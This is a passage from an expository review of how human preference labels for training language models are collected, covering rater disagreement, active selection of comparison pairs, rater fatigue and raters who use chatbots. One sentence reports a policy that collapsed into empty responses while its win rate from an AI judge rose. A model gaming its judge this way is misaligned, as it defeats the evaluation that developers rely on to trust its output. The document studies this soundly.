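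This suggests a one-point difference between two experts may mean very little, since the same expert's scores can differ by as much from one time to the next. But the researchers don't say how many scores they collected the second time. The percentages are all multiples of 12.5%, so there may have been as few as eight.

Stronger evidence comes from a study, cited by Borgohain and Mariathas, in which pathologists diagnosed the same breast biopsies on two occasions. For samples with atypia, a borderline abnormality, they repeated their diagnosis only 53% of the time. The physicians in HealthBench never judged the same case twice, but if they were similarly inconsistent, a substantial part of their unexplained disagreement would be error.

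The time between two judgments of the same output affects what comparing them can show. People may remember what they chose a few days earlier, but after three months they may have learned something or changed their minds, in which case a different score reflects a new standard rather than an error. The ten people who judged chatbot responses a second time had waited only three days, so the changes in which response they preferred are more likely to be errors.

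Lin's team also found a reason to be careful with experts' explanations. They tried to make a small model score like each expert by editing it with a description of the expert's background. When they added the criteria the expert claimed to use, the model matched seven of the nine experts less well and only one better. The editing method may handle long descriptions badly, but the experts also wrote down their criteria after scoring, so some may have described how they thought they judged rather than how they actually did. The psychiatrists' interviews have the same weakness, except where the scores confirm the explanation, as Expert C's long run of 2s does.

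### The case for a wider pool

If raters have different standards, a developer can ask a broader range of people and record each answer without reducing them all to one label. Gruber, Alber and colleagues argue for this in data labeling generally in *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025). They separate reasonable differences between people, which they call human label variation, from annotation errors. A label can then be a set of proportions, such as 60% for A and 40% for B, or a range of plausible proportions.

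The argument is strongest when all the raters are competent and consistent. Suppose six of ten psychiatrists rating a chatbot think it should always remind users that it is an AI, and the other four think the reminder drives people away. A reward model trained on their majority votes will reward the reminder. If the developer replaces two of the six with people who agree with the four, a reward model trained on the new panel's votes will penalize it. No rater made a mistake in either case, and the outputs they rated were the same. The developer has let its hiring decide how the chatbot treats vulnerable people, probably without noticing.

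More labels from the same pool would only measure that pool more precisely, and averaging them can be even worse. If the ten psychiatrists split five to five, the reward model learns that the reminder makes no difference, although all ten think it matters. Whether the trained model includes the reminder can then depend on whatever else the reward model scores highly, such as shorter answers.

Jafari and colleagues describe averaging as a policy choice for this reason, and they point out whom it might harm. A chatbot that keeps its distance and refers everyone elsewhere may fail people who can't afford other care, and one that is too willing to continue the conversation may fail someone in an acute crisis. They also suggest that patients, caregivers and community health workers, who have relevant knowledge too, might judge the same responses differently from psychiatrists.

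A developer that keeps each rater's answers can later weight the raters differently without collecting the labels again. It can also treat disagreement as a warning and have people review the kinds of conversation on which experts are most divided.

None of this helps with plain mistakes. A wider pool that includes people who can't check a drug dose will produce more wrong labels about doses, and recording those labels as diversity would only keep the errors in the data. Gruber and colleagues also warn of circular reasoning, in which people often decide that a task is subjective because raters disagree, then excuse the disagreement because the task is subjective.

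Repeated judgments are one way to tell error from a difference of standards. Another, which Gruber and colleagues take from earlier work, is to ask annotators to explain their labels and then have annotators judge whether each explanation is valid. If two people choose opposite outputs and both explanations are valid, the developer has good reason to keep both labels. If one explanation relies on a false claim about the drug, the developer can discard that label.

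A wider pool also costs more for each item. A developer with a budget of 50,000 labels can get one opinion on each of 50,000 pairs or five opinions on each of 10,000. The second plan shows where people disagree but covers fewer outputs, a serious loss if the policy is changing quickly. Gruber and colleagues suggest choosing annotators partly for their perspectives, which might reduce the number of opinions needed. The extra cost makes sense for questions like the AI reminder, but the law professors' answers suggest that a wider pool would be less useful where a profession already shares much of its standard.

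### Training still needs one decision

A reasonable objection is that the developer has to combine the raters' answers in the end, however carefully it records their disagreement. The chatbot either gives the reminder or it doesn't, and the reinforcement learning algorithm needs one score for each response. Adding patients and caregivers makes combining the answers harder, as Jafari and colleagues acknowledge, because the developer will probably have more standards to reconcile.

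A developer who records the proportion of raters who prefer each response still has to choose whose judgments count. A reward based on those proportions is a vote, and its result depends on who votes and how much weight each vote gets. The developer could instead train a separate reward model for each group and require that no group's score fall too low, but would then have to decide what counts as a group and how low is too low.

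The objection is correct about the final step, but it doesn't justify collecting only one label from the beginning. The developer needs the separate answers, not just the majority's choice, to work out how the policy's reward would change under a different weighting, and other people need them to question the weighting it chose.

The developer may also be able to set different standards for different uses. Jafari and colleagues suggest that a service with a known purpose, such as a crisis line, could give more weight to experts whose approach suits it. With a general chatbot, the developer can't tell in advance whether a user will be curious about coping strategies or in danger. The chatbot would have to infer this from the conversation and adjust its standard as the signs changed, which the team calls an unsolved problem. Until it is solved, the developer has to choose a default standard,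 and following the majority of whichever raters it happened to hire is a poor way to choose one.

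## Whether choosing comparisons actively pays

A developer that has chosen its raters still has to decide which outputs to show them. If a policy generates 16 answers to a prompt, there are 120 possible pairs, and raters may have time for only one. Active learning methods calculate which pair to show. Most take the raters as given, but dual active learning chooses the raters too.

### Three rules that pick different pairs

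Many methods train several reward models from different random starting points, known as an ensemble, and compare their predictions. Suppose four reward models estimate the chance that a rater will prefer answer A to answer B:

| Pair | The four estimates | Average | Rule that picks this pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two similar recipes | 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 50% | Least certain prediction |
| Two answers about tax | 90%, 90%, 20%, 20% | 55% | Most disagreement |
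| A good letter and a garbled one | 98%, 98%, 98%, 98% | 98% | Largest predicted gap |

The simplest rule, uncertainty sampling, selects the recipes because the models' average prediction for them is closest to 50%. But all four models predict a nearly even split on the recipes. If they are right, raters will split evenly no matter how many the developer asks, and the developer will learn almost nothing from another label.

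The tax answers are different, because at least two of the models must be badly wrong and a label helps to show which. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) describes two ways to find such pairs. Ensemble disagreement picks the pair on which the models' predictions vary most. Information gain takes the uncertainty of the average prediction and subtracts the average uncertainty of the individual predictions. If uncertainty is measured in bits, with a toss-up counting as 1 and a certainty as 0, the information gain is about 0.4 for the tax answers and 0 for both the recipes and the letters.

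The argument for choosing the letters is that a policy may learn more from a clear contrast between good and bad than from two answers of similar quality. The apparent drawback is that they waste a rater's time, since everyone can predict the rater's judgment.

### An early failure with human labels

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, tested the first two rules, uncertainty sampling and ensemble disagreement, on human comparisons of summaries that Stiennon's team had collected. They drew 16 comparisons at random, revealed the human label for the one that looked most informative, and repeated this until they had 4,096 labels. Neither rule produced a significantly more accurate reward model than random choice. Christiano and colleagues had earlier found that a similar disagreement rule helped in about three quarters of their simulated robotics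 tasks and Atari games.

Gleave and Irving suspect that uncertainty sampling kept choosing pairs like the recipes, on which people's answers are mostly noise. Choosing pairs on which the ensemble's reward models disagreed should have avoided this, so they tested whether disagreement predicted the models' errors. They replaced the human labels with labels from a model whose exact probabilities they knew. The correlation between the ensemble's disagreement and its error was never above 0.36. All the reward models had started from the same pretrained language model, and the researchers think this made them too similar for their disagreement to reveal their errors.

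### The case for large gaps

Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) report much better results in *ActiveUltraFeedback*. For each prompt, 30 open models of very different sizes wrote a response. An ensemble estimated each response's quality and gave a range of plausible scores around the estimate. A selection rule then chose two responses, and a large language model, Qwen 3 235B, decided which was better.

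The team proposed two rules for choosing pairs of responses with a large gap in quality. Suppose the plausible scores are 3.5 to 4.5 for response A, 1 to 5 for B and 0.5 to 1.5 for C. DeltaUCB picks the pair with the largest possible gap, B and C, which could differ by 4.5, even though A's estimated score is higher than B's. Double reverse Thompson sampling (DRTS) draws a random score from each range and takes the response with the highest, then draws again and takes the response with the lowest. It would choose A as the better response about three quarters of the time and B otherwise, and almost always C as the worse one. Both rules favor pairs with large gaps but still try responses whose quality is uncertain.

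The researchers used the labeled pairs to train an 8-billion-parameter policy with direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts the policy on the labels without a separate reward model. They also trained a reward model on the same pairs. The table shows percentage-point improvements over the starting model on four benchmarks for the policy and one for the reward model.

| How the pair was chosen | Average gap on the judge's 1–5 scale | Policy | Reward model |
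|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.96 | +4.6 | +27.8 |
| Widest uncertainty (InfoMax) | 0.51 | +1.6 | +29.7 |
| Two responses likely to be best | 0.27 | +2.3 | +22.4 |
| DRTS | 2.78 | +12.7 | +31.2 |
| DeltaUCB | 2.59 | +12.0 | +33.9 |
| Always a large and a small Qwen model | 1.63 | +13.7 | +10.0 |

Policies trained on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by the new rules beat policies trained on 60,000 random pairs. The claim that selection needs as little as one-sixth of the labels comes from this result. Much of the policy's gain was on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark, but DRTS also produced about twice the improvement that random choice did on the other three benchmarks.

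The saving was much smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 selected pairs to match the results of training on the full dataset without active selection. Even the advantage in the table is doubtful, because when the researchers repeated DRTS and DeltaUCB with five random seeds, the reward model's average gains were 27.7 and 28.2 points, about the same as for random choice. The policy's gains held up better, at 11.4 and 10.1 points.

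The method in the last row of the table produced the best policy without using any labels, which weakens the case for active learning. It used a fixed pairing, assuming that a model with 32 billion parameters had written a better response than one with 0.6 billion. So large gaps seem to help mainly because of the contrast between the responses, not the judge's verdict, which was usually predictable. Active selection was still more versatile, since the fixed pairing did badly for reward models and with two alternatives to DPO. But the fixed pairing's success is little help in working out how to get the most from a rater's judgment.

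### The case for near-ties

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue for almost the opposite choice. They want a reward model that predicts the preferred output correctly in every pair, so labels should go to pairs whose winner is still in doubt. Their practical rule gives each pair the score

score = w − |g|

where g is the estimated quality gap and w is the margin of error around it. If a pair has an estimated gap of 3 with a margin of 1.5, the score is −1.5, because even the lowest plausible gap favors the same output. A pair with a gap of 0.2 and a margin of 0.6 scores 0.4. The rule asks about the second pair, although the first has the wider margin.

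Earlier methods had worst-case guarantees, which give the same number of labels whether a problem is easy or hard. Zhao and Jun prove what they believe is the first guarantee that depends on the problem's difficulty. The guarantee applies to a more elaborate version of their method, and when no gap is very large, its main term is close to the minimum number of labels that any method would need.

They illustrate the possible saving with d unrelated pairs, all with a gap of 1 except for one with a small gap, ε. A method that uses only margins of error collects labels for every pair until the hardest is settled, which takes on the order of d/ε² labels. The new rule drops each easy pair once its winner is clear, so it needs on the order of d + 1/ε² labels. With 100 pairs and a smallest gap of 0.1, that is 10,000 labels versus 200, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

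However, about half of those 200 labels go to the pair where the choice matters least. The guarantee treats a wrong prediction as equally bad whether the outputs differ by 0.1 or by 3. This suits a reward model that must rank everything, but it is a poor measure of what helps the policy. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) instead proposes labeling the uncertain pairs that matter most for improving the policy.

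Zhao and Jun also tested their rule on the human labels from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness project. They kept a small language model fixed and trained only a simple scoring layer on top of it, which matches the assumptions of their theory. Over 50 runs, the rule produced more accurate reward models than random choice and four other methods. When the reward models were used to pick the best of eight new responses, the differences were less certain, and some confidence intervals included zero.

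### The case for choosing at random

These studies chose from fixed collections of outputs or from the responses of many other models. During online preference learning, the candidates come from the current policy, and in that setting random choice did well in Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*. The team trained four small policies, with between 1.7 and 7 billion parameters, using DPO on fresh outputs. It compared random pairs with a single selection strategy, which worked in two stages:

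1. It kept the prompts for which the policy's responses had the highest entropy, a measure of how unpredictable they were.
2. From these, it chose the pairs with the largest predicted gap, using the policy's own implied scores.

Under DPO, an output's implied score depends on how much more likely the policy has become to write it since training began.

AI judges supplied every label. They ranged from DeBERTa, a weak reward model, to three sizes of GPT-5, and included Beaver, which specializes in safety, and Skywork, a strong general reward model. The table shows selected results as the share of comparisons each policy won against its own starting version, averaged over three runs.

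| Task and judge | Policy | Random pairs | Selected pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, Skywork | Llama-3.2-3B | 77.1% | 72.7% |
| Harmlessness, Skywork | Qwen3-1.7B | 60.9% | 61.5% |
| Harmlessness, GPT-5-mini | Llama-3.2-3B | 85.5% | 78.5% |
| Harmlessness, GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-1.7B | 85.1% | 66.4% |
| General instructions, GPT-5 | Qwen2.5-7B | 54.7% | 49.0% |
| Harmlessness, DeBERTa | Gemma-2B | 78.9% | 97.4% |

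Random choice had a higher average than the active strategy in 17 of the 27 combinations of task, judge and policy. This was true of every combination with a GPT-5 judge, sometimes by a wide margin, so the active strategy made results worse there.

Gemma's apparent success with selection, at 97.4%, is measured against random runs that varied enormously, including some in which the policy collapsed. Gemma's accuracy on general benchmarks fell by an average of 12.4 points with random pairs and 0.4 with selected ones. Oh and colleagues conclude that selection may protect fragile models from such collapses, but their other results make this doubtful. When DeBERTa judged Llama on general instructions, Llama's accuracy fell by 9.4 points with selected pairs and rose by 1.1 with random ones. Each average comes from only three runs, so it depends heavily on which runs happened to fail.

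The collapses also show that a win rate can mean little when it comes from an AI judge. In one run with Beaver as the judge, Gemma ended up giving empty responses to all 16 sample prompts, while its win rate rose above 70%.

Oh and colleagues offer two explanations for their main result. The first is that outputs from the current policy are already relevant to what the policy needs to learn, so a random pair is a good one. The second is that modern models learn so much before preference training that they mostly need to adjust their style, and broad coverage is enough for that. They acknowledge that they tested one strategy, two sources of prompts and no large models.

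They also count computing time against selection, since each round took 181 seconds instead of 9. That matters when labels come from an AI judge. If people spent three minutes judging each pair in a batch of 64, the round would take over three hours of their time, and three extra minutes of computing would hardly matter.

### Selection that worked on the current policy's outputs

Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) got the opposite result at Google DeepMind in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, also with fresh outputs. Their policy, a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, wrote 16 responses to each prompt. The method then chose the pair on which predictions varied most across an ensemble of 100 small networks on top of the reward model. One prompt asked whether a comment about water was positive or negative, and the responses included "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." The method ranked that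 pair as least informative and chose one in which the answers were "positive" and "Neutral".

With fewer than 20,000 labels, the method matched a policy trained on 200,000 labels of the original model's outputs. Much of that tenfold reduction comes from training online, which did much better than training on the original model's outputs even with random pairs, but selecting the pairs improved results by another large margin. The team also projects a thousandfold reduction at a million labels, but this is much weaker evidence because it extends fitted curves far beyond the data.

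### Why the results differ

| Study | What it selected | Source of the outputs | Source of the labels | Compared with random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gleave and Irving | Pairs | Fixed collection | People | No better |
| Zhao and Jun | Pairs | Fixed collection | People | Better |
| Melikidze and colleagues | Two of 30 responses | Many other models | AI judge | Much better for the policy |
| Oh and colleagues | Prompts, then pairs | Current policy | AI judges | Usually no better, sometimes worse |
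| Asghari and colleagues | Two of 16 responses | Current policy | Simulated by a reward model | Better |

The source of the outputs can't be the whole explanation, since Oh's and Asghari's teams both used the current policy and got conflicting results. It probably does explain why large gaps helped Melikidze's team so much. The team's 30 models of different sizes produced both excellent and terrible responses, while a single policy's responses are more alike. DRTS did substantially worse when the team kept only the 15 largest models, but five large and five small models worked nearly as well as all 30. A developer could widen the range by including outputs from earlier checkpoints, as Anthropic did, though some of the labels would then be for outputs the policy no longer produces.

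The quality of the predictions matters too. Oh's team and Melikidze's both looked for large gaps, but Oh's team had much poorer information. In their method, the policy is identical to its starting version when training begins, so every implied gap is zero and the rule gives no basis for choosing between comparisons. Melikidze's ensemble, by contrast, was built on a strong existing reward model.

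Selecting prompts may also have done harm. Asghari's and Melikidze's teams chose a pair for every prompt, so they kept the full range of topics, whereas Oh's strategy discarded prompts. Its entropy formula, as written, sums over the whole response, which would favor prompts that invite long answers. If the policy needs broad coverage, as Oh and colleagues believe, a rule that narrows the range of prompts will tend to do worse than choosing prompts at random.

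How a system uses its labels may explain more than any of this. Under DPO, each labeled pair is also a training example for the policy, so it needs a clear contrast. Asghari's system separates the two uses. It collects labels for pairs on which the reward models disagree, then also trains the policy, without further labels, on the responses that the improved reward model scores highest and lowest. The results for InfoMax fit this account. Pairs with the widest uncertainty were worse than random ones for training a policy directly, but at least as good for training a reward model. A developer with a separate reward model therefore has more reason to select uncertain pairs than one using DPO.

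### What AI labels leave unknown

AI judges or reward models supplied the labels in all three studies that trained a policy. Asghari and colleagues sampled simulated choices from the standard formula, using the same β for every pair. A rater simulated this way spends no longer on hard comparisons than on easy ones and never takes shortcuts. The judge in *ActiveUltraFeedback* agreed with human preferences only 62.7% of the time on AlpacaEval, so a rule for choosing comparisons that works well with its labels may not work as well with human labels.

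The difference matters most for rules that select uncertain comparisons. Reward models may disagree about the tax answers because the answers are unusual, and an ordinary rater may be no better at judging them. If the rater goes by polish, the algorithm has used its budget on the least reliable labels available. If people disagree because they hold different standards, as the psychiatrists did about reminding users that they are talking to an AI, uncertainty sampling will keep returning to the same kind of question without settling it. Comparisons with large gaps carry less of this risk because people usually find them easy, but the developer could also have guessed the results.

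Evidence from human labels is mixed. Gleave and Irving found no benefit, while Zhao and Jun found one with a simple reward model. On the human preferences in PRISM, choosing comparisons alone did slightly worse than random choice at picking responses people liked. Ye and Benton, who used a model as the expert, also found that selecting samples did not help. In the three tests with human labels, people had judged the outputs before the algorithm chose any of them, so nobody measured how raters perform when they see only the pairs that are difficult for an algorithm.

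Counting labels can therefore overstate how much work selection saves. If selection cuts the number of comparisons from 10,000 to 5,000, but the selected pairs take six minutes each instead of three, both plans need 500 hours of rating. Raters will probably also agree less often, because the easy pairs are gone.

A developer can test this by giving its raters a random batch and a selected batch of comparisons from the same checkpoint, mixed together so that the raters don't know which is which. It can then train one reward model on each batch, with equal rating hours for both, and see which model better predicts people's choices on a separate set of random pairs.

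## How tiredness and time limit human judgment

A policy's later outputs may be longer than its early ones, with mistakes that are harder to find. A rater who could compare two short summaries in a minute may need seven minutes to compare two long reports. If the developer still allows one minute, the rater will judge worse without having lost any ability. Replacing a large pool of raters with a few experts can make this worse, because each expert then has more comparisons to judge.

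### How long comparisons take

In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators took an average of 419 seconds, about seven minutes, to choose between two long responses to a difficult query. At that pace, 10,000 comparisons take about 1,160 hours. Forty raters would each need to work 29 hours, but four experts would each need to work 291 hours, which is more than seven 40-hour weeks.

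Annotators seem to spend most of that time reading. They took only 9% longer, 455 seconds, when they also marked the passages they liked and disliked. A language model then rewrote the disliked passages, so each comparison produced an average of 10.4 training pairs instead of one. A developer short of rating time can therefore ask annotators more about outputs they have already read, though most of the additional pairs depend on the model's rewriting.

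Raters also differ greatly in speed. For *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven annotators compared 60 pairs of stories of about 450 words each and rated them on six qualities. The median time was 5.2 minutes per pair, but individual medians ranged from 108 to 418 seconds. The fastest annotator must have read at 500 words a minute or more, about twice the usual speed. The researchers kept this person's ratings, partly because the annotator was a professional reader and partly because the pace stayed steady. A steady pace is evidence against growing haste, but it doesn't rule out skimming every pair.

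### Agreement that fell over seven batches

There is little direct evidence that people get worse at comparing model outputs during long sessions. *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (2025) reports such a decline, and a smaller one with its own labeling method. But the study compared groups of only five annotators, so differences between the people could explain the result.

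*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) is a more detailed study of a simpler task. Three students labeled 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa, as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate. After some training, they worked through seven batches of about 500 tweets, and their kappa fell from 0.92 in the first to 0.60 in the last. This version of kappa uses the same figure for chance agreement whatever mix of labels people use, so a change in the mix can't lower it by itself. With five labels, the fall means two students agreed on about 94% of tweets at first and 68% at the end.

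The researchers also looked for "autopilot" labeling, in which a tired annotator repeatedly gives the same label. The average run of identical labels grew from 1.4–1.5 tweets in training to 1.7–1.9 in the last two batches, although the trend was clear for only two of the three students. Longer runs are weak evidence of tiredness, because the later batches may have contained more tweets of one kind. If the tweets came in random order, the label shares in the final dataset would produce runs of about 1.6 by chance, and a student who carefully labeled 60% of a batch neutral, 30% negative and 10% positive would average about 1.85.

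Speed did not explain the fall in agreement either. The median time per tweet dropped from about 20 seconds to under 9, but the biggest drop came between the first and second batches, when agreement stayed steady. People also get faster with practice, so a developer shouldn't dismiss raters just for speeding up.

The best predictor was how far apart in time the students had labeled the same tweet:

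| Time between the first and last label | Tweets | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 minute | 901 | 0.98 |
| 1 to 60 minutes | 120 | 0.80 |
| 1 hour to 1 day | 386 | 0.80 |
| Over 1 day | 2,148 | 0.65 |

Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that people who work at the same time have similar energy and treat borderline cases alike. They recommend that annotators finish each batch within a set period. But the long delays came mostly in the later batches, so the table may partly reflect other changes between batches. The fifth batch, where agreement fell most, coincided with university deadlines and tests. Three students who label a tweet within the same minute may also be sitting together and comparing answers, even though the labeling tool hid their labels from one another.

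### Hidden repeats

None of the students labeled the same tweet twice, so the study can't show whether the students or the tweets had changed. A developer can tell the difference by mixing some of Monday's comparisons into Friday's work without telling the rater. The outputs are the same, so if the rater's answers differ, the change must come from the rater.

If a rater's choices often change from the longer answer to the shorter one, but seldom the reverse, the rater's standard has probably shifted. Changes that are equally common in both directions look more like random error. To find out whether such error has increased, the developer also needs a baseline, such as comparisons that the rater judged twice on Monday.

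In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026), two of the researchers judged whether 1,000 uses of "rather than" in academic papers were annoying or legitimate. In each of two batches, the study repeated 40 early items later, hidden under new identifiers. One researcher gave the same label to 61 of the 80 repeats, and the other to 67.

The first researcher felt increasingly annoyed as the work went on, but their labels did not shift overall. Among the repeated items, three changed to "annoying" and four changed from it. The second researcher called 5.6% of the uses in 2026 papers annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, done on a different day. The rate stayed roughly flat within each batch.

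This is some evidence against drift within a batch, but 80 repeats would reveal only a large change. The design also had no early baseline, so it can't show whether random error grew. Hired raters may tire sooner than the two researchers, who had chosen the subject and cared about the result.

What repeated comparisons measure depends on how the developer presents them. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) separates consistency over time, under otherwise unchanged conditions, from consistency when the two outputs swap places. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) combined the two by repeating pairs after a delay with the outputs swapped, and its annotators still gave very stable judgments of how similar the outputs were. If their judgments had changed, the researchers could not have told whether time or order was responsible. The same study included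 pairs of identical responses, which annotators gave the top similarity score 46 of 48 times. Such pairs catch annotators who aren't reading, but someone too tired to find a subtle mistake could still pass.

When the policy changes, a developer can ask raters to repeat both old and new comparisons. If a rater remains consistent on the old pairs but not on the new ones, the new pairs are probably closer in quality or harder to check, and the rater is probably not tired.

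### A rater who is careful only some of the time

The choice formula assumes that a rater considers every comparison. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, add the possibility that the rater doesn't. In their model, the rater judges each comparison carefully with probability η and otherwise flips a coin. (They are a different group from the one that developed dual active learning.)

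When raters guess at random on some comparisons, their labels favor the better output less often, but still more often than not. If a careful rater would pick the better output 88% of the time, one who is careful on 80% of comparisons and guesses on the rest picks it 0.8 × 88% + 0.2 × 50%, or about 80% of the time. A reward model trained on those picks underestimates the gap in quality between the outputs. For close pairs, the developer needs about 1.56 (1/0.8²) times as many labels to make up for the lost information.

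Carelessness also differs from a low β. As the quality gap grows, an attentive rater with any β above zero approaches 100% accuracy, but this careless rater can never exceed 90%. Mistakes on obvious pairs are therefore a sign of inattention.

To estimate η, a developer can have an expert judge some of the same pairs. The rater and the expert then agree with probability

P(agree) = (1 + cη)/2

where c measures how strongly careful people agree on those pairs. If 60% of careful people prefer output A, and the expert has the same 60% chance of preferring it, c is only 0.04. Hidden repeats follow the same formula, but c becomes 1 − δ. Here δ measures how unstable a careful rater's own preferences are, from 0 for someone who always repeats the same choice to 1 for someone whose second choice is unrelated to the first.

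The table compares a rater who is always careful with one who is careful 80% of the time. The last column gives the estimated number of checks the developer needs to tell them apart with a 5% risk of each kind of mistake.

| Type of check | Agreement, always careful | Agreement, 80% careful | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert, on pairs that split people 60–40 | 52.0% | 51.6% | about 170,000 |
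| Expert, on pairs that split people 95–5 | 90.5% | 82.4% | about 190 |
| Hidden repeats, δ = 0.1 | 95.0% | 86.0% | about 110 |

Real datasets fall between the first two rows. On three of the four that the team examined, even an ideal test with access to the true preferences would need 100 to 500 checked labels per rater. If a rater produces 1,000 labels a week and an expert has to check several hundred of them, the expert might as well do the labeling. The team therefore recommends hidden repeats.

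That recommendation depends on δ being small, which it is when careful raters split because they hold different standards. But if they split 60–40 because they are all partly guessing between nearly equal outputs, c is again 0.04, and repeats are no better than an expert.

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people who compared the same chatbot responses again after three days kept their preference in 68% of cases overall. Even if everyone had been careful both times, δ would be about 0.64, far above the 0.1 in the table. The participants could also answer "about the same", so the model fits them only roughly. Still, a developer who dismissed everyone below a fixed level of consistency could lose careful raters as the outputs became closer in quality. The developer could avoid much of this problem by repeating pairs with an obvious winner.

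Careless raters may not choose at random either. A rater in a hurry may always pick the longer answer, which takes no thought and gives the same result every time a comparison is repeated. The model also keeps η the same for every comparison, so it can't represent a rater who starts the day carefully and gets tired by the afternoon.

### Paying for care

*How Humans Help LLMs* also considers how to pay raters when the developer can't see how careful they are. One option is a fixed bonus for passing a set number of checks. The other is pay that rises steadily with the share of checks passed. In both cases, the developer does worse than if it could observe η directly, and the loss shrinks as the number of checks, n, increases:

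- with a fixed bonus, roughly in proportion to 1/√(n log n);
- with steadily rising pay, in proportion to 1/n.

Quadrupling the checks therefore cuts the loss to a quarter with steadily rising pay, but only to slightly less than half with a bonus. The team proves that no pay scheme shrinks the loss at a faster rate than steadily rising pay. Earlier researchers favored bonuses, but they assumed workers choose from a few fixed levels of effort, whereas a rater can be slightly more or less careful.

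These mathematical results apply to raters who respond to pay as the model assumes. In practice, paying for consistency could encourage raters to always pick the longer answer. A developer using such a scheme would also need some checks with known answers, including pairs in which the shorter answer is clearly better.

### Sending work to whoever is least tired

Mortágua (2025), in *Improving Annotator Selection in Active Learning*, designed a system that ranks the available annotators for each item by past accuracy, then adjusts the ranking for their current mood and for tiredness, based on how much they have labeled that day. The items came from simple classification tasks, such as recognizing handwritten digits, not comparisons of outputs.

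Mortágua simulated all the annotators, in three groups of 30, and assumed how much mood and tiredness changed their accuracy. Each point of mood on a ten-point scale changed accuracy by 6%, a figure adapted from studies of productivity in other kinds of work. Annotators became tired after 50 labels in up to two consecutive work periods, and more tired after every 20 labels beyond that. Mortágua found no measurements of how much tiredness lowers accuracy, so each step lowered it by 2% in one set of tests and 4% in another.

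The system produced 37% more correct labels than one that used only past accuracy when each step carried a 2% penalty, and 42% more when the penalty was 4%. The trained models' accuracy improved much less, by 2.5% and 3.7%. The system had access to every annotator's mood and workload and used the same penalties as the simulation, so these results show how much perfect information would help under the assumed effects, and aren't evidence that the effects are real.

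Sharing the work equally among annotators would have been much simpler and might have done nearly as well, though Mortágua didn't test it. Each work period had 204 labels, so an annotator who did them all would pass eight steps of tiredness. With equal sharing, each of the 30 annotators would have labeled about 14 items in two periods, and nobody would have become tired. A developer can share work this way without measuring anyone's mood, unless the pool has only a few experts.

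### Raters who ask an AI

A rater who is tired or short of time can also give the task to a chatbot. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers for *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026). Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowd workers, 44 had noticed workers using language models. The true share may be higher, since experienced researchers noticed it more often. Nine of the researchers said they had used AI to fill in parts of the survey itself. Earlier studies cited in the paper estimated that 30% to 40% of crowd workers used models to write text, and 34% of participants on Prolific admitted using them for open-ended questions.

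These figures are about written answers, and none of these studies measured how often raters in preference training let a model choose between two outputs. The retail expert who asked a chatbot to write prompts shows that paid experts sometimes use AI for related work, but we can't tell from one case how common this is.

AI use is harder to detect in a comparison than in an essay. *Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) points out that programs that look for AI writing need text, and a choice between A and B contains none. Hidden repeats and attention checks may not help either, because a chatbot can answer them consistently and never gets tired. For *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026), researchers banned AI, blocked known browser agents and flagged anyone who copied the text of an item. They acknowledge that no such measures can rule out AI use. A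 rater could still photograph the screen with a phone.

Raters who ask a chatbot for answers do the most damage when a developer is paying them to check an AI judge. If the chatbot is similar to the judge, they will tend to repeat the judge's mistakes, and their agreement will look like human confirmation. The developer can compare each rater's choices with those of popular chatbots and look more closely at anyone who matches one much more often than other raters do. A close match doesn't prove that the rater used a chatbot, since a good rater and a good model may agree for good reasons. A short conversation about why the rater chose an answer would be better evidence.

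### Tiredness, haste and lack of knowledge

When a rater misses a mistake, the developer can show the same output to that person again under different conditions. A rater who finds the mistake after a night's rest was probably tired the first time, and shorter sessions or a larger pool of raters should help. If rest makes no difference but another ten minutes does, the developer had allowed too little time or paid in a way that encouraged the rater to rush. A rater who still misses the mistake when rested and unhurried probably lacks the necessary knowledge, so the developer needs an expert or some form of assistance. Seeing the output a second time may itself help, so some raters should see it again under the original conditions for comparison.

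Lack of time may explain why raters made errors about stories too long to read in three minutes. It may also explain part of the gap between WMT's annotators and linguists with unlimited time. It can't explain why people missed critical errors in model-written summaries, because those people had no time limit.

Experts can have more than one of these problems. A lawyer who judges contracts for eight hours may know the law well and still overlook a missing clause when tired at the end of the day. Hiring a more senior lawyer to work the same hours would cost more and not prevent the tiredness.
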